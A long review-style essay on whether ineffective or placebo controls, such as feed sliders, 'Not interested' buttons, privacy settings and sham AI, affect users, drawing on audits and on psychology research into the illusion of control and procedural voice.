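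Participants also misunderstood Facebook's advertising settings. Eight thought that switching off personalisation, or removing interests or advertisers from their profile, would reduce the number of ads, but these settings only change which ads appear. Eight thought that switching off personalisation would stop Facebook from giving their personal information to advertisers, although Facebook states that advertisers don't have access to it. The second belief isn't clearly a mistake, because Facebook's statement was the participants' only evidence of what happens to the data.

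Long explanations did not prevent such errors. The one for ads based on data from "partners" was more than 153 words long, yet four people who wanted to stop ads based on their own profile information switched off the partner setting instead. Participants still wanted control, and 33 of the 35 who completed a guided tour of the settings changed at least one. Some settings also revert without making that clear. The 2020 paper cites an earlier study of people who had sorted their Facebook feed by date and did not know that Facebook would return it to "Top Stories" after a while.

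A control can belong in two groups, because a vague label makes a narrow setting easy to misunderstand. The table lists each control under its main problem.

| Setting | Main problem | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal on some cookie banners | Inert | Independent tests |
| Following accounts on TikTok's website | Apparently inert | One independent test |
| YouTube's Settings page, for recommendations | Inert | A design review |
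| YouTube's "Not interested" | Too narrow: little effect beside a playing video, and possibly weak unless repeated | Two independent tests |
| YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" | Too narrow for removing a topic, but effective against the channel | Two independent tests |
| TikTok's "Not Interested" | Mostly works, but renewed watching can undo it | Independent test with bots |
| Facebook's "Friends Only" (before 2019) | Too narrow: friends' apps could still collect data | US regulator |
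| Facebook's sorting by date | Too narrow: it expired | Earlier study of users |
| Google's "Web & App Activity" | Too narrow, or misunderstood according to Google | Jury verdict |
| Facebook's ad preferences and account deactivation | Misunderstood | Interviews, with the company's account of what the settings do |
| TikTok's AI slider and Instagram's topic list | Unknown | The companies' word |

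### When more control leads to more disclosure

A privacy setting can also change what people are willing to reveal. Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein tested this in *Misplaced Confidences* (2013). In one experiment, university students answered personal questions for profiles on a new campus website. The researchers told some students that every profile would be published and others that half would be, chosen at random. The second group was less willing to answer, even though their profiles were less likely to be published. The researchers argue that the random selection took away these students' sense of control over whether their answers were published.

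Another of their experiments gave some participants an explicit choice about whether the researchers could publish their answers. These participants revealed more sensitive information and allowed its publication, which left them more exposed than participants with less control. The researchers call this the control paradox.

Participants in that experiment decided whether to publish their answers, but they had no say over who would read them or what readers would do with them. Control over publication seems to have reassured them about what would happen afterward. "Friends Only" offered the same kind of reassurance, since users could choose which people saw a post but not what those people's apps did with it. If the setting led users to share more, it may have left some of them with less privacy than they would have had without it. The experiments make that plausible, but they did not measure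 what Facebook's users shared.

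## Does a setting that does not work make users more satisfied?

Feeling in control might make a service more pleasant to use, as well as making people willing to reveal things. That would give companies a reason to add settings, whether or not they work. Two experiments with Twitter feeds tested this. In the first, from 2018, a slider made people clearly more satisfied even when its effects were random. The second, published in 2025, found almost no gain in satisfaction.

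### The 2018 experiment

Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied feed settings whose effect is hard for a user to check, and found that people were more satisfied when they had a control, whether it worked or not. In two paired studies, one with interviews and one online, they used a feed system they had built. Participants saw a feed with no control or with a slider for choosing how popular its posts should be. Some sliders worked, while others filled the feed at random.

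The random slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. Hsu and colleagues report this figure and got it from Vaccaro, who worked on both experiments. One point is the distance between neighbouring answers, such as "neither agree nor disagree" and "somewhat agree". That is a large effect for a slider that gives people no say over how popular the posts are.

When the feed didn't match what participants expected, they often blamed themselves, whether the sliders worked or were random. According to Hsu and colleagues, participants easily found reasons why posts that seemed wrong still fitted the setting. Someone who asks for popular posts and gets an obscure one might decide that she picked the wrong slider position, or that the post is popular among people she doesn't know. If users reason like this, a company will receive few complaints about a broken setting, so a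 lack of complaints isn't evidence that the setting works.

People don't always blame themselves, though. Many of the YouTube users in Mozilla's survey thought the controls did nothing, and Windsor's residents reported working crosswalk buttons as broken. These people had used these controls in daily life, while the participants in the experiment had only just seen the slider and had little reason to suspect that researchers would give them a broken one.

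Vaccaro and colleagues also looked at how people controlled their feeds on real platforms. The existing settings had little effect on satisfaction, and people often improvised instead, such as by scrolling quickly past posts they didn't want. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, similarly reports that only 26 percent of people say they have ever used content controls, the settings that reduce how much sensitive material a platform shows. Of those who knew about the controls but didn't use them, 26 percent said they lacked the time and 14 percent found them too complex. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Are content controls the answer to helping people curate their online feeds?* suggests that people may prefer to skip content or block accounts as they go. On TikTok, however, skipping works less well than the "Not Interested" button, so people may be choosing the less effective method.

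### Four possible explanations

It was unclear why a random slider would please anyone. Hsu and colleagues considered four explanations.

*Expectation* is the closest to the placebo effect in medicine. People who expect the slider to improve the feed will use it, feel they have shaped the feed, and then judge the posts more favorably. They may assume popular posts are better, or notice the posts that fit the setting and overlook the rest.

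The *clicking* explanation does not require users to believe anything about the slider. After years of using screens, people may have learned to associate clicking with something good, so that any click followed by a visible change pleases them a little.

People may also value just having the option, which the researchers call sovereignty. If so, a slider would please them even if they never touched it. People who took the 2020 tour of Facebook's settings left most of them unchanged but still appreciated learning about them.

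*Randomness* would make the slider a real improvement instead of a placebo, if people simply prefer a more varied feed.

These explanations lead to different advice. If people like having settings they don't use, a company can gain goodwill just by advertising new settings, and regulators should be wary of such announcements. If they like randomness in the feed, the company can get the same benefit honestly by varying the feed.

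### The 2025 experiment

Hsu and colleagues ran their experiment in an online survey in the spring of 2023. Participants came from a panel of randomly sampled US households, which makes them more representative than the volunteers in most studies of this kind. The researchers discarded unreliable answers and those of people who had seen an older version of the slider, which left 762 participants. Each chose up to six topics, such as sports or news, and browsed tweets on those topics for 60 seconds without using their own Twitter account. They could scroll to load more tweets but couldn't like or reply to them.

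The researchers assigned participants at random to one of five versions of the feed:

| Version | Participants | Used the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed, no setting | 66 | – |
| Shuffled feed, no setting | 66 | – |
| Chronological feed, working slider | 254 | 80 (32%) |
| Chronological feed, placebo slider | 226 | 64 (28%) |
| Chronological feed, "Swap first two threads" button | 150 | 43 (29%) |

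Both sliders were off at first, so a participant who ignored the slider saw the same chronological feed as someone who had none. Any difference in their satisfaction would come from having the option. The swap button gave people something to click but hardly changed the feed, so it tested whether clicking itself made people more satisfied.

Afterwards, participants rated four statements on five-point scales. Two were about satisfaction, such as "I enjoyed browsing the feed", and two were about control, such as "I felt in control". The researchers combined each pair into a score from 0 to 8.

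Average satisfaction was nearly the same in all five groups. The largest estimated gap, between the working slider and the shuffled feed with no setting, was 0.13 points after conversion to a seven-point scale, about an eighth of the effect from 2018. The placebo slider's estimated advantage over having no slider was therefore at most 0.13 points. The researchers put a 96 percent probability on the largest gap being below 0.45 points, and their data were also compatible with no gap.

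The placebo slider may have affected the people who used it. Using it raised their estimated chance of feeling in control from 8 to 12 percent. People who felt more in control were also more satisfied, and the researchers estimate that using the slider increased satisfaction by a similarly small amount. The estimates for the working slider were similar. The table shows the results for each explanation in this study and in a later follow-up with Twitter users.

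| Explanation | Prediction | Main experiment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | People who use a slider feel more in control, and so like the feed more | Supported, but the effect was small | Supported, but the effect was small |
| Clicking | People who click anything like the feed more, without feeling more in control | Not supported | Unclear |
| Having the option | People with a slider feel more in control and like the feed more, even if they don't use it | Not supported | Mixed: more feeling of control, but no more satisfaction |
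| Randomness | People with no setting prefer a shuffled feed | Not supported | Barely tested, with only five ratings |

The support for expectation is weaker than the table suggests, because participants chose whether to use the slider. People who like trying out settings may also tend to feel in control, whatever the slider does. The researchers adjusted for some such differences, including how far people see themselves as responsible for events in their lives, but others may remain. They also measured control and satisfaction in the same questionnaire, so enjoying the feed may have led some people to say they felt in control of it. They did not ask what participants expected, because asking can change expectations. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups avoids these problems and shows no clear effect.

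### Why the results differ

The two experiments differed in several ways. In 2018 the participants were Twitter users who saw more than one version of the feed, and their slider had no explanation beyond its label. To find out whether these differences mattered, Hsu and colleagues ran two follow-up experiments in July 2023 with people who used Twitter at least once a month. They combined the results with those from original survey participants who had used their own accounts. This gave them 177 ratings from 123 people, all looking at their own feeds. Twenty-seven of these people tried the feed with no slider, with the working slider and with the placebo, in varying order. Another 24 had a slider that was always on and was labelled only "Popularity".

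These participants were about twice as likely to use a slider, with 60 to 67 percent doing so depending on the version, perhaps because they cared more about their own feeds. But average satisfaction was the same with the working slider as with no slider, and the researchers' upper estimate for the gain was 0.43 points. People who saw the plain feed after a slider rated it about the same as people who saw it first, so a sense of loss when the slider disappeared is unlikely to explain the 2018 result.

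The follow-up also helps answer the objection that most people in the main experiment ignored the slider. If a slider affects only the people who use it, its effect per user is the average effect divided by the share of people who used it. In the main experiment, the upper estimate of 0.45 points divided by 32 percent gives about 1.4 points per user, so an effect as large as the one in 2018 remains possible. In the follow-up, 0.43 points divided by 64 percent gives about 0.7. This is a rough calculation for the working slider, but it suggests that low use alone can't explain the difference.

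The most convincing explanation is that the random slider of 2018 gave people new posts, even though it did not control their popularity. Hsu and colleagues point out that the earlier system showed only ten posts at a time. Participants who never used a control saw the same ten posts throughout, while those who moved the slider saw others. In the later experiment, people could find more posts by scrolling. This would explain why the random slider pleased people as much as the real one in 2018. Researchers could test this by comparing the random slider with a button labelled "More posts".

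If this explanation is right, it weakens the finding about satisfaction but not the one about self-blame. People may have liked the random slider for a sensible reason and still wrongly believed that it sorted posts by popularity. The 2025 experiment did not examine how people made sense of a feed that surprised them, so only the 2018 study supports the finding about self-blame.

### What the working slider adds

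Neither the placebo slider nor the working one did much for satisfaction, so comparing them reveals little about how much of a working setting's benefit a placebo could provide. Perhaps few people want a popularity slider, especially for a feed of tweets on topics they have just picked from a list. A placebo version of a setting that people care about, such as one that hides posts about a recent bereavement, could raise or lower satisfaction more.

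Most of the tweets were also stale. The researchers had meant to refresh them daily, but their server crashed six days into the study and nobody noticed for five weeks. About 90 percent of the participants who saw these feeds got tweets from the same pool. The crash affected all five groups, so it shouldn't favour any of them, but it may have made the exercise less engaging. The follow-up avoided the problem by using people's own feeds and found equally small effects.

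If people are about equally satisfied with a working setting, a broken one and none at all, as the result for the working slider suggests, companies and regulators can't use satisfaction surveys to tell which settings work. They need to test what a setting does to the feed, as the audits of YouTube and TikTok did.

A stronger feeling of control does not always make people like a service more. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, made real changes to TikTok's website and had 20 people use each version for between four and 12 minutes. When participants had to tap each video to play it, their average score on a questionnaire about sense of agency was 5.25, compared with 4.56 for ordinary TikTok. When the feed paused after a fixed number of videos until they chose to continue, the score was 4.75, not significantly different from ordinary TikTok. But participants preferred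 the pauses to tapping. One said they opened TikTok to be carried along and would find it frustrating to have to start every video. Hsu (2024), in *Building better settings for online content curation*, also concluded that users don't want direct control over everything.

Participants in the slider experiment may also have understood "control" in two ways. In the follow-up, people with a slider felt more in control even if they hadn't used it, but only those who used it enjoyed the feed more. Hsu and colleagues suggest that people who didn't use the slider may have meant that they could have changed the feed, while those who used it meant that they had changed it. In the main experiment, answers to the two questions about control correlated only loosely (0.36, against 0.66 for the two about satisfaction), which fits the idea that the questions measured different things.

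All of these results come from short sessions. Sixty seconds is enough to pass the time but not to look for anything in particular. If people had browsed for longer, they might have used either slider to relieve boredom by bringing up different posts. Someone who wanted to know what was popular might have been pleased with the placebo because they believed the false picture it gave them. The slider also changed the feed at once, whereas a button such as "See less like this" works slowly and for an unknown time, and a request to delete personal data may produce no visible result at all. Nobody in the experiment came back the next day. The experiment can't show whether a placebo would do better when people can't check it, or worse once they have used it for a month.

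### Sham AI and other placebos in technology

Other studies have found clearer placebo effects, often without giving people anything to control. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to solve word puzzles online and told some of them that an AI would watch them through their webcams and choose puzzles of suitable difficulty. No such AI existed, and everyone got the same treatment.

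Their first experiment had 369 participants in three groups. One group was told about the webcam system, another was told that a system would make the puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, and the third was told to expect no help. Both descriptions of an AI raised people's expectations, but the groups' error rates did not differ significantly. In the second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles with and without the supposed webcam system. They thought they had performed better with the AI, but their errors again did not differ significantly.

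Kosch and colleagues also report that people with higher expectations solved more puzzles. This doesn't show that believing in the AI improved performance, since people who are good at word puzzles have reason to expect to do well. The comparison between conditions is better evidence, and in it the sham AI changed only how well people thought they had done.

Studies of games have found similar effects. Players felt more immersed when they could collect power-ups that did nothing, or when they were told that an AI was adapting the difficulty. They enjoyed an online game more when the screen displayed a shorter network delay, regardless of the actual delay. Hsu and colleagues warn that fake power-ups have the same weakness as the slider from 2018, because players may simply have liked collecting flashy objects. The displayed delay is a cleaner test because a number in the corner of the screen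 is not very enjoyable in itself. Outside games, people judged an "emotion meter" for their writing to be accurate even though its readings were random.

Kosch and colleagues describe a robot study by Paepcke and Takayama in which all participants used the same interface. Those who had heard that it had many features liked it more than those who had heard that it had only a few. In another study, players' heart rates rose in response to sham game elements that supposedly made their characters more powerful. Around 2014, the dating site OkCupid showed some users high compatibility scores regardless of their true scores. These users were almost twice as likely to start and keep up a conversation as users who saw low scores. A false description can therefore change what people think and do, at least when they base their decision on the description.

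One possible reason sham AI had a clearer effect than a sham slider is that people couldn't observe what they were rating. A puzzle solver doesn't know how many puzzles she would have solved without help, so a claim about an AI can easily sway her estimate, whereas someone who has just read a dull feed knows that it was dull. If so, placebo controls should be most persuasive where people can't see the outcome, as with privacy settings, but none of these experiments tested that.

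### When expectations work against a setting

High expectations can also make users less satisfied. Kosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers showed players good or bad ratings of a game before they played it. Players who had seen good ratings rated the game higher if it met their expectations, but disappointment lowered their ratings by even more.

Offering users a filter seems to make them more satisfied even when the filter does nothing. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed all respondents identical posts from a fictional platform, but offered half of them the choice of a placebo filter for toxic political content. Those offered the choice were more satisfied with the platform. However, those who chose the filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who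 had not had the choice.

This fits the 2018 finding better than the 2025 one, because an offer alone improved people's opinion. But it improved their opinion of the platform, whereas Hsu and colleagues asked only about the feed. A placebo setting might make users think better of a company while making them more critical of what they see. Alqabandi and colleagues think the choice raised expectations, so people examined the posts more strictly. They also suggest that some respondents were trying to train the algorithm. If so, a harsh rating was partly an instruction to the algorithm as well as a description of how the post seemed.

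Even a working filter might not have satisfied users. In a second experiment, people who saw only positive posts gave higher hostility ratings than people who saw a mixture of positive and negative ones. Without nasty posts for comparison, mildly unpleasant ones may stand out more.

People who have been let down often enough may come to expect nothing from any setting. Hsu and colleagues suggest that this could produce a *nocebo effect*, the reverse of a placebo effect, in which low expectations make a working setting less satisfying. They mention two possible symptoms: believing that online tracking is inevitable, and thinking that personalised ads still appear after switching them off. If Hsu and colleagues are right, a company that offers a placebo setting also makes users less satisfied with its working settings, and perhaps with those of other companies.

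So far this is a hypothesis. The belief that tracking is inevitable isn't necessarily a nocebo effect, since audits of cookie banners suggest that it may often be correct. To demonstrate a nocebo effect, researchers would have to give two groups the same working setting, reduce one group's trust in it and find that group less satisfied. A 2024 experiment on sham AI came close to this, but its result points against a nocebo effect. Hsu and colleagues report that people thought they performed better with an imaginary AI even when it had been described to them as unreliable, possibly because they already had a high opinion of AI. One discouraging description may not be enough to change that opinion, but it is also a weaker reason for distrust than years of pressing "Not interested" and still seeing the same videos.

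People who distrust settings may regain trust if they can check what a setting has done. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes a tool for the social network Bluesky that turns people's actions in the feed into explicit preferences and lets them inspect the results. Ten participants compared three versions with increasingly rich controls. Their experience depended less on how many controls they had than on whether they could verify the outcome and correct it when it was wrong. A study of ten people can't establish a general rule. A tool of this kind would also make a random slider easy to detect.

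## Does a choice that changes nothing help the person who makes it?

The slider experiments tested whether people enjoyed a minute of browsing a little more. Psychologists have made larger claims about feeling in control, including that it reduces stress, helps people persist at difficult tasks and lengthens their lives. Several of these claims come from experiments in the 1970s, which are easy to confuse because they all seem to be about perceived control. Participants in these experiments either wrongly believed they had control, had a real power they didn't use, or made real decisions about small things. Only the first kind of experiment tests placebo control directly.

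### Controls that only seemed to work

In 1970, Geer, Davison and Gatchel ran the clearest test. They gave 40 people six-second electric shocks and asked them to react as soon as each shock began. After ten trials, they told half the people that reacting faster would shorten the shocks. They told the other half only that the shocks would get shorter. Everyone then received three-second shocks, however fast they reacted.

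The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and is a common sign of arousal. Participants who believed they had control showed fewer spontaneous responses and reacted less strongly to the start of each shock. Both groups expected relief and got the same amount of it, so the difference must come from what they believed about its cause. Neither group had any actual control, so this is evidence that a placebo control can calm people.

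Geer and colleagues studied only 40 people in a single session, and the shocks did get shorter, as the researchers had promised. Participants who tried to react faster saw the result they hoped for, as people do when they press a dead crosswalk button and the light eventually changes. But when an office worker turns a dummy thermostat in a cold room, the room stays cold. The study did not test what happens when people believe they have control and nothing improves.

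*Controllability and human stress* (1979) proposes the "Minimax hypothesis" to explain why control is calming. People who control an unpleasant event think that relief comes from their own response, which they can rely on in future, so they know that the worst won't happen. People without control have no such guarantee, because relief from another source might not come again. In the shock experiment, a participant could tell herself that the six-second shocks would not return as long as she stayed quick. The hypothesis fits most of the data the paper reviews, but it fits all of them only with the added assumption that unpleasant events hurt less when a person is relaxed.

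If the hypothesis is right, a placebo control should help most when people are afraid of something getting worse, and only while they trust the control. A feed slider might do so little partly because people browsing tweets about sports have little to fear from a bad tweet.

False control can also affect how long people persist. Studer, Geniole and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, asked 70 adults to light a bulb on a screen by pressing one of two buttons, but the choice of button made no difference. The bulb lit up on 70 percent of attempts for one group, 50 percent for another and 30 percent for a third. People reported more control the more often it lit up.

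The researchers then paid for each success, gradually cutting the payment from ten cents to one. Everyone now succeeded half the time and could stop whenever they liked. People from the 70 percent group completed an average of 169 of 200 possible attempts, compared with 159 in the 50 percent group and 148 in the 30 percent group.

The feeling of control may not have caused this, since frequent success may also put people in a good mood or lead them to expect more success. People who rated their control higher did persist longer, and Studer and colleagues estimated that these ratings accounted for most of the effect. But an optimistic person may both report more control and persist longer, without one causing the other.

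Their second experiment gives more reason for doubt. First, 99 men played the light-bulb game with a success rate of either 75 or 25 percent. They then competed against a fictitious opponent whose success rate rose from 50 to 80 percent while theirs stayed at 50. Each round cost two cents to enter, and they could leave with their winnings at any time. The men who had been more successful in the first game stayed for about 18 more rounds than the others, but the men's ratings of their own control did not explain the difference.

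They also finished with about 40 cents less, a difference just short of statistical significance. Studer and colleagues hope that illusory control could help patients continue with rehabilitation, where extra practice is useful. Their competition shows the risk, because the sensible choice there was to quit. In both experiments everyone had the same two useless buttons, and only the rate of success varied. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of early success than about giving someone placebo control.

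Newer work has the same difficulty. *Sense of control buffers against stress* describes a task tested in two large online samples, but its reviewers wanted clearer evidence that the benefit came from control rather than from how often people were rewarded.

### A stop button that people left alone

*Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress* (Klein, Faraday and Quigley, 2004) summarises David Glass and Jerome Singer's studies of how loud noise affects people after it ends. People adapted quickly to noise they could neither predict nor control, but once it stopped they tolerated less frustration, gave up sooner and performed worse on tasks. These after-effects were weaker in people who believed they could control the noise.

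The experimenters had given these people a button for stopping the noise and asked them not to press it. A dentist offers the same kind of control by telling a patient to raise a hand if the pain becomes too much. The patient may feel better knowing that she can, even if she never does.

The experiments are at best indirect support for placebo control. A disconnected button would have felt the same as long as nobody pressed it, so the benefit came from believing the button worked, not from using it. But the button did work, so the experiments are not evidence that people are content with a dead one. A dead button would have failed the people who most need a stop button, those who press it because they can no longer stand the noise.

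Klein and colleagues add that the after-effects were also weaker when the noise was predictable. The button may therefore have helped partly by making the situation more predictable, since a person who can stop the noise knows it won't become unbearable. This fits the Minimax hypothesis. It also suggests that telling people what will happen and when is a more honest way to comfort those who can't have control.

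### Real choices in a nursing home

Langer and Rodin suspected that some nursing home residents were in poor condition partly because they had nothing left to decide (*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, 1976). They tested this on two floors of a home in Hamden, Connecticut. According to the World Database of Happiness, in *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the home's administrator called a meeting on each floor, stressing the residents' responsibility for themselves on the fourth floor and the staff's responsibility for them on the second. Residents of the fourth floor were also free to make choices and looked after a plant, while the staff made the decisions and tended the plants on the second floor.

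The residents with more responsibility became more alert and active and had a greater sense of well-being. Three weeks after the meetings, the average happiness rating had risen from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fallen from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. These ratings cover only 45 people, about half of the residents.

The residents made real decisions, so whatever the study shows, it isn't about placebo control. A plant would have died if its owner had forgotten to water it. The residents' choices were small compared with what they had given up by moving into the home, but they affected daily life. A manager who cites the study to justify giving people a pretend choice has misread it.

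The study is best known for a claim about mortality. When the researchers returned after 18 months, seven of the 47 residents in the responsibility group had died (15 percent), compared with 13 of the 44 in the other group (30 percent). They originally reported the difference as highly significant, with a z-score of 3.14. A z-score measures how far a result lies from the average expected by chance alone, and scores above 1.96 usually count as significant. Hall reports in *Hotels and houseplants* that a correction published a year later reduced the score to 1.73. Green (2014), a psychologist who looked up the correction, gives 1.74 and a probability of about 8 percent that chance alone would produce a difference this large. He also ran a more common test on the raw numbers, and that result was not significant either.

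Few people seem to have noticed the correction. James Coyne, a psychologist who thinks the effect on mortality was probably spurious, found that other researchers had cited the study 848 times and the correction six times, according to the McKnight's article *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*

Hall goes further and says that there was no true effect on mortality, but the numbers can't establish that either. Twice as many deaths in one group would matter a great deal if the difference were real, but 91 residents are too few to tell. His objection to the method is stronger. The researchers assigned whole floors to the two treatments, so one floor may have had healthier residents, better staff or more sunlight. The usual significance tests don't account for this because they assume that residents are independent. The correction concerned only mortality,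 but the assignment by floor also weakens the findings on alertness and happiness.

### Choosing a lottery ticket

The nursing-home residents could affect their surroundings, but Langer had argued in 1975 that people feel more likely to succeed even when they choose between equally good options. In her best-known study, people paid a dollar for a ticket in a football lottery. Some chose their ticket and others were given one. When somebody later offered to buy the tickets, those who had chosen theirs asked for $8.67 on average, while the others asked for $1.96. Those who had chosen were also more reluctant to exchange their tickets.

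Langer's finding became a textbook example of the illusion of control. But Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that people could ask a high price for a ticket they chose while knowing it was no more likely to win than any other. The tickets carried football players, letters or symbols, so people who chose may have picked one they liked and wanted to keep it. They may also have worried about regret, since selling a ticket that then wins is painful, and perhaps more so if the seller picked it.

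Klusowski and colleagues expected the effect to be robust. In their 17 experiments, some participants chose their numbers and others got random ones. They were usually asked directly how likely they felt they were to win or how much they wanted to bet. The researchers kept the prizes small because earlier research suggested that the illusion is more common when little is at stake. In two experiments they also varied whether people chose before or after the computer drew the winning number, but this made no difference.

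They ran similar experiments with chocolates, where "winning" meant getting one that tasted good. In a laboratory, participants saw four identical-looking chocolates and heard that the flavours might differ, although all four were plain dark chocolate. Each participant either picked one or received one at random, then ate and rated it.

| Situation and measure | People who chose | People who did not choose |
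|---|---|---|
| Lottery with equal odds: how likely they felt to win (1–9) | 5.49 | 5.45 |
| Lottery with equal odds: amount bet out of $0.50 | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| Lottery with unequal odds: amount bet out of $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| Picture of unlabelled chocolates: expected satisfaction (1–9) | 6.37 | 6.19 |
| Picture of labelled chocolates: expected satisfaction (1–9) | 7.84 | 6.04 |
| Real chocolate: satisfaction after eating it (1–9) | 7.11 | 7.00 |

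Choice had a clear effect only in the lottery with unequal odds and with the labelled chocolates, where choosing let people get something better. These two results show that the measures could detect an effect of choice when there was one. The other four differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The chocolate-eating experiment comes closest to testing whether an empty choice makes people happier. With 301 participants, it can't rule out a small benefit of up to about half a point on the nine-point scale. Another 152 people could pick a chocolate themselves or have one picked for them, and 69 percent preferred not to choose. If many people enjoyed choosing for its own sake, this figure should have been much lower.

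### How a prior belief can look like an illusion

Klusowski and colleagues did find some differences when they asked for exact probabilities. In one experiment, each participant had one of three identical boxes, one of which contained a dollar. On average, people who had chosen their box gave it a 35.6 percent chance of containing the money, while those who had received one at random gave it 32.1 percent. This difference can arise even if choosing a box doesn't change what anyone believes about it, although it looks like the illusion that Langer described.

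Suppose 80 out of 100 people think the three boxes are equally likely to win. The other 20 each have a hunch about one box, and give it a 50 percent chance and the other two 25 percent each. If everyone chooses, the 20 pick their favourites, so the average estimate for a person's own box is 0.8 × 33.3 + 0.2 × 50, or 36.7 percent. If everyone gets a random box, the 20 get their favourites only a third of the time, so their estimates average 33.3 percent, the same as everyone else's. The choosers seem over three points more optimistic, even though choosing didn't change anyone's beliefs about the boxes.

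To separate the two explanations, the researchers asked people to estimate each of the three boxes' chances of winning, then looked at each person's highest estimate, whether or not it was for their own box. That estimate should rise after people choose if choosing creates an illusion, but stay the same if choosing only lets them act on a hunch.

Choosing a box did not raise the odds people gave their favourite box. In one of the two experiments designed to test this, the estimate for the favourite box averaged 39.9 percent among people who had not yet chosen or received a box, 38.4 percent among people who had chosen one and 39.7 percent among people who had received one at random. In the other experiment, the choosers again had the lowest average. Between a quarter and a third of participants gave unequal odds before they had a box, even though the instructions said that every box had the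 same chance. Klusowski and colleagues don't know why, but superstition, past experience and distrust of the experimenter are all possible reasons.

The same problem can affect studies of software settings. If people who distrust a default setting can change it, they will rate the result higher than people who must keep a randomly assigned setting, even if all the settings do the same thing. A researcher who asks only about each person's final setting will conclude that having a choice made people more confident.

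Klusowski and colleagues studied only choice. Competition, familiarity, active involvement or frequent success might still create an illusion of control, and frequent success raised the ratings in the light-bulb experiments. They also asked mostly about the chance of a good outcome. A person may enjoy choosing a box, or feel in charge while choosing, without expecting to win more often.

### Choices about unimportant details

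Enjoyment is central to research on motivation, where the choices usually change something trivial rather than nothing. For example, a pupil might choose the colour of the pen she uses for a maths exercise. Her choice doesn't affect the maths, but she does get the colour she likes.

Patall, Cooper and Robinson combined 41 studies of choice in a 2008 meta-analysis. They found that choice increased people's motivation to do a task for its own sake, and that choices irrelevant to the task increased it more than choices about the task itself. This may be because choosing a colour is easy, whereas choosing between exercises takes thought and can go wrong. But the comparison was between different studies, and the studies of trivial choices may have differed in other ways. The benefit was larger for children than for adults. It was also larger when the people without a choice were under strict control,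 so some of the apparent benefit may have come from their annoyance at being told what to do.

Sports scientists have made a similar claim about learning movements. In a typical experiment, people in one group each choose something about their practice, such as when to receive feedback or which colour of golf ball to use. Each person in a second group gets whatever a partner in the first group chose. Both groups later take a test. Published studies suggested that the people who chose learned better.

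McKay and colleagues examined this research in a 2022 meta-analysis and found strong signs of publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results and leave the rest unpublished. The benefit appeared in published studies but not in unpublished ones. After they corrected for this bias, the benefit was too small to distinguish confidently from zero. Many of these experiments gave people a useful choice, such as when to get feedback. If useful choices hardly improve learning, an irrelevant one, such as the colour of a golf ball, is unlikely to do more. The finding does not directly refute Patall and colleagues, who looked mainly at motivation, but it is a reason to expect their estimates to be too high as well.

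Someone who offers people a choice between identical options should not expect it to make them more hopeful or more satisfied. A choice of colour may make a dull task a little more pleasant, especially for a child, because she gets a colour she likes. The best case for an empty choice is the situation Geer and colleagues tested, where people face something painful, believe they can limit it and then see it improve. But that evidence covers one short session in which nothing gave people reason to doubt their control. A hospital or employer that used the same trick for months would depend on things continuing to improve by themselves, and on nobody testing the control when they didn't.

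## Does being heard help when it cannot change the decision?

Choosing between identical boxes does little for the person choosing, but someone who states her view might value being heard even if the decision goes against her. Studies of *procedural justice*, the fairness of how a decision is made rather than of its result, have repeatedly found that people consider a procedure fairer when they can have their say.

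There are two main explanations for why people value voice. The *instrumental* account, which goes back to John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's studies of courtroom procedures in the 1970s, is that people expect voice to get them a better result. Behind this idea is a distinction, described in *Voice Content* (Menke, 1990), between control over the verdict and control over the process. A party to a lawsuit has only the second, because she chooses which evidence and arguments the judge hears. The *relational* account is that voice shows people that those in charge respect their opinions and see them as full members of the group.

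The accounts differ on whether it helps people to have a say that can't change the decision. If people care only about the result, having such a say should be worthless, and Menke relays a warning from Tyler, Rasinski and Spodick that it may even leave them more dissatisfied. But it could still help if it conveys respect. The answer matters to organisations that find it easier to hold a hearing than to make a concession.

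### Speaking after the decision

Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested the two accounts in 1990 by varying when people could speak. An experimenter set a work goal for 179 students. Some could give their views beforehand, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Fairness ratings were highest among the students who spoke beforehand and lowest among those who had no say. This suggests that people care about influence but also about something else, since even those who spoke afterwards gave higher ratings than those who had no say. The students' sense of control explained only part of the benefit of having a say.

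This reasoning assumes that the students who spoke afterwards thought it was too late to change the goal, but they may have known it was set and still hoped to change it. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) mentions research by Shapiro and Brett in which people who spoke after a decision often thought they might still affect their outcome. So some of the benefit of speaking late may come from hoping to change the outcome rather than from feeling respected.

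Hildreth and colleagues showed how easily having a say gives people hope. They asked 129 students to list as many uses as possible for a cardboard box, and told them that the more creative half would win $5. Some students could then write about why their ideas deserved to win, while the others had to write about their hometown. Everyone estimated their chances of winning before hearing the result.

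Students who had argued their case in writing were more confident of winning. The gap was about two thirds of a standard deviation, so a typical student with a say was more hopeful than roughly three quarters of those without one. Letting everyone argue could not improve the average student's chances, because half of the students would win in any case. The writing exercise was a placebo control that could not help any individual either, because the experimenters never graded the work and picked the "winners" at random. They admitted this at the end and paid everyone the $5.

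Hildreth and colleagues concluded from their two experiments that this optimism explains only part of why people find voice fair. In the experiment described above, students' expectations of winning were almost unrelated to their fairness ratings, with a correlation of 0.035. People who are given a say without influence may therefore appreciate the respect but also expect a better result than they will get.

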